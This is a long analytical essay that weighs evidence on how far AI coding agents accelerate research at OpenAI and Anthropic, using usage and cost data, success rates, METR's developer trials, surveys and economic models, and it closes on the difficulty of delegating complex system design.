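In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI priced the agents' tokens at the rates outside customers pay. Its own costs are presumably lower, so these figures are a better measure of how much computation the agents used than of OpenAI's spending.

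OpenAI described median use at the start of the year as modest. The chart starts at $0 for the first week of January, according to *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (박정환 [Park], 2026), a Korean summary of the report. At least half the researchers therefore had no recorded use that week. It was a holiday week, and some use went unrecorded, but Pachocki had given up typing all his code months earlier, so he was probably ahead of most of OpenAI's research staff in using coding agents.

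In a company-wide account of agent use, OpenAI reported that the median active user in research produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Customer support had the next largest increase, at 32 times. These multiples depend heavily on how little people used agents in November 2025. Willison (2026) commented that this way of working took off at OpenAI in 2026, "like pretty much everyone else".

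By October the median had reached $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000.

The median therefore roughly quadrupled in about two months, but researchers didn't necessarily give agents four times as much work. The dollar figure would also quadruple if someone repeated the same task with a model that costs twice as much per token and produces twice as many tokens. The possible causes OpenAI listed include more expensive models and changes in how models and harnesses behave.

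### Running time

In mid-August the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so that is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, slightly more than one agent would supply by running for 24 hours.

The figure is also an average, and the spending data suggest that use is very uneven. If nine out of ten researchers each ran one agent-workday a day and the tenth ran 22, the average would still be 3.1.

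The figure measures running time, "rather than discoveries, successful experiments, model improvements, or researcher productivity", as Popular AI (2026) put it in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that makes no progress all night adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in that time, and a slow model adds more than a fast one that does the same job. Popular AI objected to reading the figure as evidence that research at OpenAI had become three times faster. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that the number may also sound like extra researchers.

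OpenAI had conceded most of this in the report. It wrote that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. As agents take over more work, the tasks they do badly will take up more of people's time and hold back the rest. OpenAI still thought the data fitted its staff's impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". In an essay about what businesses can gain from AI, however, OpenAI used the 3.1 figure to illustrate how more capable models make more work worth doing, though it added that people still set the research priorities.

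Running time also gives a rough check on Pachocki's remark in March that at OpenAI "you manage a group of Codex agents". Before June, the agents' total running time was below total human labour, so the average researcher in March ran less than eight agent-hours a day, or less than one agent for a full workday. Someone who ran four agents for an hour and a half each would fit both the remark and the data, but Pachocki was probably describing the heavier users.

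His description fitted OpenAI's records better by the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the average had risen from about half an agent-workday per researcher to 5.7. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a job, so a person can reach a peak of four by giving one instruction to one agent.

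### Experiments, code and questions to colleagues

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than running time. In August 2026, the number run per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some training for safety reasons until 6 August.

The rise in experiments coincided with the adoption of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. With more chips, researchers would have run more experiments even without Codex. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could compare teams that had the same computing power but adopted agents at different times. Even then, the count would give a failed or repeated run the same weight as an experiment that changes the next model, and the extra experiments may be less valuable.

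Lines of code are a worse measure, because a researcher who accepts the kind of bloated code Karpathy complained about changes many more lines for the same result and may need longer to review them. In September OpenAI said that researchers were contributing code faster, but cautioned that the amount of code has an uncertain relationship to research progress. In November it still listed lines of code changed, along with experiments, among its measures of output.

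The best of the activity measures may be how often researchers ask other teams for help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

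Leaving an agent on increases its running time but doesn't by itself reduce how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Researchers who have stopped asking have presumably found something that works as well or is at least quicker. More reliable infrastructure could also explain the decline, and some researchers may be accepting wrong answers from an agent that a colleague would have corrected. But OpenAI's staff also reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and much of research coding consists of problems like overnight crashes.

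### Which parts of research the agents do

To see what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of frontier AI research. Epoch AI modelled this scheme on O*NET, a database that describes occupations by their tasks. Each phase contains narrower kinds of work. The running phase, for example, covers training runs, tests, hardware and serving models to users.

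In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of the agents' output. Every category grew between January and August, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share.

This fits the division Pachocki described, in which people choose the direction and agents carry out the work. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because token counts only measure the length of the output. The decision to study text order takes one sentence, while the scripts and debugging for that experiment may take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even if an agent made every important decision in a lab, planning would still be a tiny share of its output.

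OpenAI gave more direct evidence when it wrote that people still set the research agenda, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Its November interviews partly support this. OpenAI sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, which The Rundown AI reported it had been testing in August, and researchers credited those ideas to people. For the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

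OpenAI also estimated how people divided their own effort among research areas. Their work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracked. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July, rather than to agents freeing people for this work.

### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

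A success rate comes closer to testing Pachocki's account than any count of activity. OpenAI estimates this rate with an AI agent it calls an agentic classifier. The classifier groups tasks by how long they would have taken a person, and labels them as successes or failures when it can find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI also tracks whether a person had to intervene.

Suppose the researcher with the text-order experiment asks an agent to fix her reordering script. If the next run finishes and she adds the change to the shared code, the records are evidence that the agent succeeded. If she first has to tell the agent that it loaded the wrong texts, it succeeded with an intervention. If she closes the session and never mentions the script again, she may have got what she wanted or given up.

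OpenAI leaves uncertain outcomes out of its charts. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The classifier can also be wrong. If 35 tasks in 100 succeed and it mistakes ten of the 65 failures for successes, the measured success rate is 45%. This kind of mistake is easy to make with research code, because a script with a silent bug looks finished. People may also discover a problem only after the work appears complete. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as The Rundown AI notes. The September report didn't give the total number of tasks or compare the classifier's labels with human judgements, so outsiders can't estimate how often the classifier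 errs. If its errors stay about the same from month to month, they distort the measured success rate more than the trend in that rate.

Anthropic also relies partly on ratings by its own model, Claude, to measure its progress. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of all Anthropic's research work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, which cover only the work researchers delegated.

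### Success in March and in October

OpenAI used an updated method to compare March, the month of Pachocki's interview, with October. The first two columns of figures below show the unassisted success rates, as given by EconoTimes, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, using a typical task from each range.

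| Time a person would need | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October | Break-even time, March | Break-even time, October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours (calculated for 3) | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours (calculated for 6) | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

The break-even time is the longest a researcher can spend instructing the agent and checking its work before delegation stops saving human hours. The calculation assumes, as it did for Pachocki's experiments, that the researcher does the job herself whenever the agent fails. For a task of *H* hours and a success rate of *p*, she saves *pH* hours on average, minus the time she spends on the agent. In March, delegating a three-hour task saved time on average only if she spent less than 41 minutes on the agent. Checking a research script properly could easily take that long.

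This calculation understates the agents' usefulness, because an agent's work is often still useful when it can't finish a task alone. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Suppose that in March agents completed 13% of six-hour tasks alone and another 17% with an hour of help. The break-even time would rise from 47 to 98 minutes.

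For the same reason, the agents' work may still have been useful in the 77% of tasks where they did not succeed unassisted. But with a 23% success rate, a researcher who handed over a half-day task in March and walked away would usually have come back to find it unfinished or wrong.

Pachocki's weekend experiments are consistent with these rates. In March, the agent completed about 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so a researcher who delegated ten of them had a 75% chance of at least one unassisted success (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

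But Pachocki's tasks were much longer than that. He estimated a week of coding for each. In March the success rate fell from 23% to 13% as the length of the task doubled. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would have completed about 2% of week-long tasks without help, and a researcher would have needed to try roughly 30 of them for an even chance of at least one success. The same crude projection gives about 15% for October, which means four tries for an even chance.

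Pachocki said he could now run such experiments, so he probably did better than 2%. He may pick tasks that suit agents, write better instructions than most people or correct the agent during the weekend. His estimate of a week may also be too high. Any of these would explain the difference even if he was right about what he saw, but a colleague who tried the same thing in March should have expected to fail often.

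### Watching runs and writing inference code

Agents' unassisted success rate varied widely by kind of task. From 1 August to 18 October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

An agent that watches a run reads the curves and logs as they come in and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. This is valuable, especially overnight, but it can be easy to get right. If 75 runs in 100 have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem is right 75% of the time. The 79% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many real problems the agents caught and missed.

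Inference code can give correct answers in every test and still be too slow to use. It divides a model across chips, groups requests from many users and manages limited memory, so a change that speeds up one part can slow down another. Inference code resembles the complex systems that Pachocki kept for himself, although writing part of such a system is a smaller job than designing all of it.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the low rate as a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding tasks. That overstates the failures, since the 75% includes any tasks that an agent completed with a person's help.

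The difference between tasks also makes the improvement since March harder to interpret. Suppose that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and that researchers delegate nothing else. If one in ten delegated tasks is monitoring, the overall success rate is about 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to four in ten, the rate rises to about 47% without any improvement in the agents.

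OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they assigned to agents. Its September data lend some support to this concern, because monitoring runs was one of the categories that had grown notably since January. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour inference task fall into the same group.

Success rates can also understate progress, because people who come to trust agents tend to give them harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks than before. Rates at least doubled in both groups, and models improved a good deal between March and October, so better agents probably explain much of the rise. OpenAI could find out how much by running each new model on the same fixed set of past tasks.

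All these rates are also limited because in September OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, and the most important research questions often don't have one for months. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, makes this objection to most tests of research agents. In the essay's own test, the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and frontier agents received those questions and thousands of dollars' worth of API credits. The essay concludes that agents can't yet do this kind of research, in which people have to test promising hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches. An agent could therefore do very well on OpenAI's measure and still be poor at open-ended research.

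### The research intern

OpenAI said in the September report that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an automated research intern, which can do some tasks that take a few days under human direction. In March, Heaven had called the target an "autonomous" intern, which suggests less human involvement.

OpenAI did not say which measurement it based this conclusion on. The longest tasks for which its September report discussed success were four to eight hours long, while three days of work is 24 hours. Even for the shorter tasks, most successes had involved a person stepping in.

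How impressive the announcement is depends on what counts as being able to do a task. If one success under human direction is enough, Pachocki's weekend experiments had already met the goal in March, six months early. If a researcher must be able to hand over a three-day job and expect to get it back finished, OpenAI's later figures are evidence against the claim, because in October agents working without help completed only 35% of tasks lasting half a day to a day. An intermediate standard is that a system can make real progress on a three-day task with regular supervision, as many human interns do. OpenAI's records make it plausible that its agents meet this standard, but the company would have to publish results for multi-day tasks to establish it.

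### What the researchers think

The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement about research and used the phrase "AI slop", which usually means large amounts of careless machine output. Their complaints matter more than outsiders' would, because they have early access to OpenAI's models and are encouraged to use them.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

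The answer about headcount gives a rough estimate of the gain. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as much as the full team without agents, each person does 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much in the same working hours. That gain is large, but much smaller than 3.1 or 5.7 agent-workdays might suggest. The same reasoning gives only 1.4 for computing power. Researchers were less willing to lose chips than to lose colleagues, which suggests that chips are scarcer than people for many teams.

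These answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and nobody had to choose which colleagues would go. A team that has reorganised its work around agents would also lose more if they were suddenly removed than it gained by adopting them, because people would have to relearn old habits and take over code they had never read. The 1.7 figure may therefore be too high even if everyone answered honestly.

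## Controlled trials and outside estimates of the time saved

People can honestly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 controlled trial, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the size of this error by having experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. The programmers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster.

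### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete.

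The coin flip matters because programmers normally choose when to use AI. If they use it mostly on easy tasks, AI will appear to save time because those tasks are quicker anyway. Listing the tasks in advance also keeps programmers from looking more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

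The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have taken as a sign that they were working faster.

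The result applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They had also asked for tasks of at most two hours, so the trial didn't test leaving an agent to do a week's work on its own. The trial ended in June 2025, when Pachocki may still have been typing all his code in Vim.

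### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, a month before Pachocki's interview:

| Group | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
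| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. But METR considered the new trial unreliable and thought it probably understated the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept certain tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take him 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

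Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can make the measured saving much too small. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 75% on the other 40. With AI, all 100 take 64 hours, a saving of 36%. If the developer leaves those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Agents made time hard to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found speed-ups of between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Its overall estimate was about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. The reanalysis is a useful check on the tasks that developers submitted, but it can't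 directly measure the speed-up on the ones they withheld.

Pachocki's experiments would have been among the first tasks withheld from such a trial, because someone who believes that an agent can do a week of coding over a weekend is unlikely to let random assignment decide whether he does it by hand. Developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they expect a large gain, but developers in the first trial expected one too.

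METR has considered several ways to fix the design, including running shorter experiments with higher pay for participants and assigning everyone the same tasks. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research updates, included no newer trial of this kind. Most of METR's 2026 evidence on productivity comes from surveys, work records and economic models.

### Speed and value

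From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about their work around March. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

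Speed and value differ because people change what they do when some work becomes faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time a pull request takes, her old day's work of four documents and four pull requests takes six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she now produces four documents and eight pull requests in a day. Those would once have taken 12 hours, so the speed-up is 1.5. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between 1.33 and 1.5.

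The gap widens quickly as AI helps more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speed-up is 1.67 on the old work and 3 on the new. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Pachocki was talking about experiments he now gives to Codex, so his comparison is the kind that tends to give the highest number.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the sample also included people from its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

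### Estimates from work records

METR (2026) estimated the time saved using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January. A language model read condensed versions of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the work that succeeded. To estimate the staff's own time, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message.

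Time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two. These factors are in human hours and cover only work done with Claude Code, so the gain over a whole working day was probably smaller.

METR treats its factors as a soft upper limit. The language model usually gave longer time estimates than the staff did for the same work. In one small sample, tasks that the person would not otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time. Even so, the results make it plausible that someone good at running several agents could save most of the hours he would otherwise spend on the coding he delegates.

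Epoch AI applied the same method to Codex's public code. It had three AI models estimate how long each of 7,524 pull requests, merged between April 2025 and June 2026, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of their active days.

This is probably the outside evidence closest to Pachocki's weekend, since it concerns OpenAI's own software and output that one person could hardly have typed in a day. But such days were still uncommon, and a change someone merges on Friday may include work from earlier in the week. The code is also for a product, not for research experiments like his.

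### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes up a fraction *f* of some work and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* = 0.4 and *k* = 20, this is 1/(0.6 + 0.02), or about 1.6. If coding took no time, the result would still be only 1.67. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

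The answer depends on whether *f* is a share of human hours or of elapsed time. Suppose the experiment on text order takes two days of coding, five days of training and one day of analysis. A 20-fold speed-up in coding shortens it from 8 days to 6.1, a speed-up of 1.3 in elapsed time. But the researcher doesn't have to watch the training, so her work falls from 24 hours to 8.8, a speed-up of 2.7 in human hours. She can use the hours saved for another experiment if chips are free to run it.

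Labs often won't have enough chips for the extra experiments that faster coding allows. If every researcher in a lab launches three times as many runs on the same chips, the runs have to be smaller or wait in a queue. People also have to decide which runs to prioritize and whether a gap between two curves is meaningful.

In a two-hour role-playing exercise, three METR researchers kept their current priorities but pretended to have agents that could do tasks that take humans about 200 hours (METR, 2026). Research in the exercise moved at roughly three times its current pace. When a task was well within the agents' abilities, the researchers spent their time trying to understand the results, and when it was near the limit, they spent it checking the work. Because the agents were imaginary, the exercise mainly shows what experienced users expect to become scarce.

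But agents now do more than write code. They also monitor training runs, diagnose crashes and, as D'Oosterlinck described, choose some of an experiment's settings. If they make the other 60% of the work 1.3 times as fast, the overall speed-up in the first example rises from 1.6 to 2.1 times. Making coding infinitely fast would have added far less, so someone whose coding is already 20 times as fast would gain most from speeding up the rest of the work.

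The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that they don't (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of the job and every project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that people are using code for things they used to do in other ways or not at all, or that much of the new code is padding.

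Kwa instead used a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In this model, a researcher's output is multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increases and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 2.8. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as equivalent human code, and AI helps less with the code that matters most, the figure is closer to 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

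In a survey that Kwa cites, the median Anthropic employee reported producing four times as much in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found a gain that large very unlikely and estimated, with low confidence, that their work was sped up by a factor of about 1.55. METR (2026) also doubted a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

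### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trials and surveys cover people's work and don't show how much of the gain reaches the finished models. METR has since started from the models instead, at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR to examine its research, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included results from unreleased models.

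METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

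METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. In the figures METR could publish, a doubling with 80% of the increase due to AI would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

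Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has only METR's word that it found no bottlenecks.

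METR has some reasons to be careful with a company whose cooperation it needs. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but that AI companies give it access and free usage. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

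Still, METR did criticise Anthropic. In its public risk report of August, the company had put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version and considered it plausible that the total did exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Pachocki had a product to promote, but an AI company reporting against a safety threshold, as Anthropic was, may not have the same interest in making its tools sound as powerful as possible.

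A doubling in the pace of progress could mean that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, made this argument in a post the day after the assessment appeared. Models improve partly through better algorithms and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If AI helps only with the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

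Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then raises the estimate to about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at around 12. METR's first trial cast doubt on people's impressions of their own speed, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to chips. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 came months earlier, before Anthropic had its autumn models, so both estimates could be roughly right for their time.

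If Cotra is right, faster coding alone can't explain a tenfold speed-up. When coding is half of the work, the formula allows a researcher's output to double at most, and Kwa's higher estimate is still only 2.8 times. Agents would also have to speed up most of the rest of research. Yet METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come from people and agents working together.

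The assessment is also limited by its use of benchmarks, which consist of well-specified tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum on many of them. Progress could double on these benchmarks without doubling on messier research work.

### Pachocki's estimate of a week

None of these studies tested a chief scientist's experiments with the models of March 2026. They are most relevant to Pachocki's estimate that the coding would have taken him a week. In METR's first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, but developers believed they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated AI's speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If Pachocki did the same, the coding would have taken him about 27 hours rather than a 40-hour week. Even if he spent eight hours instructing the agent and checking its work, he would have finished a successful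 experiment with less than a third of the labour.

He may have been further off than that. The developers in the trial had recently done similar tasks both ways, whereas his figure of a week was only an estimate. But his error would have to be very large for a successful weekend to have lost him time. The more serious doubt is how often the weekends succeeded, so OpenAI's low success rates for March matter more here than the 2025 slowdown.

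Familiarity with the code made the slowdown in the first trial worse, which fits Pachocki's remark that the benefit depends on the person and the task. Pachocki presumably knows much of OpenAI's code well, which should reduce his gain, but a one-off experiment may be more like the small new projects where Becker and colleagues thought large speed-ups possible.

The trials provide almost no evidence on whether Pachocki is right to refuse to let AI design a complex system. In the first trial, the developers fixed bugs and added features in codebases that were ten years old on average, where people had settled most of the design long before.

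## Designing complex systems: why it is harder to hand over, and how AI does at it

In March, Pachocki did not think AI was "at the level" to design a whole complex system by itself, according to The Decoder. The designer has to choose the parts, decide how they exchange data (their interfaces), and settle trade-offs that everyone who later works on the system must accept.

One small part of the job is saving a training run's progress so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a run uses 1,024 chips and each holds one piece of the model, the simplest design has every chip write its piece to its own file. This takes little code and saves quickly, but only another group of 1,024 chips can load the files. Another design also records where each piece belongs in the whole model. That takes more work and may save more slowly, but the run can then resume on 768 or 2,048 chips.

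If the lab chooses the simple format, nothing goes wrong for the first few months. By then, hundreds of researchers have scripts that read those files, and the lab needs to move a run to a smaller cluster. To change the format, the lab has to convert the old files and repair everyone's scripts. The researcher who tests the order of training texts also makes choices in her script, such as how often to measure the model, but she can delete the script once she has her plot.

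### Why design is harder to delegate

She can give nearly complete instructions for the script: which texts to score, which two runs to compare and what to plot. For the training framework, it's possible that nobody has written down that runs will need to move between clusters, either because it seemed too obvious or because nobody knew it yet. An agent can search the company's chat channels, as D'Oosterlinck's did, but it won't find a requirement that nobody has thought of.

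*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives examples from ordinary software, such as whether an endpoint (an address where other programs send requests) needs to exist. Teams often settle such questions by trial and error. Human designers can't foresee everything either, but they are usually still around when a new need comes up, and they know whom to ask.

Faults in a design can also take months to appear. When the researcher's script crashes, the agent gets the error message in its prompt and can try again within minutes. By the time the file format causes trouble, the agent that chose it has long since finished its task, and many people have built on the format.

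Tests are little help in judging the structure. A test can confirm that the framework saves a model and loads it again, but both formats would pass. The quality of the structure depends largely on how much work later changes take, which no quick test measures.

This makes it harder to train models to design well. Models learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This can work well when a score exists. Microsoft tested a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 507 benchmark tasks, with 20 attempts at each. At first it passed 38 tasks on every attempt. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, it passed 107 on every attempt.

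A lab could also try to score designs. It could have one agent design and build a system, have other agents make twenty changes the first did not know about, and reward designs that made those changes easy. But each score would require building a whole program and then altering it twenty times. The training would also favour designs that suit the changes the lab thought of, so unwritten requirements would still be a problem.

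### How errors accumulate

Building a large system also takes many steps, and any of them can go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the whole job, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

Doug Downey, the Allen Institute researcher Heaven interviewed in March, called it "incredibly impressive" that people could delegate substantial coding tasks to tools like Codex. But he said that when tasks must be chained together, the odds of getting several right in a row tend to fall. He and his colleagues had tested leading models on a range of scientific tasks the previous summer. GPT-5 did best but still made many errors.

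Agents do much better than this arithmetic suggests, because they can test their work and repair it. If tests catch 90% of the mistakes and the agent fixes those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of success then changes as follows:

| Share of mistakes caught and fixed | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

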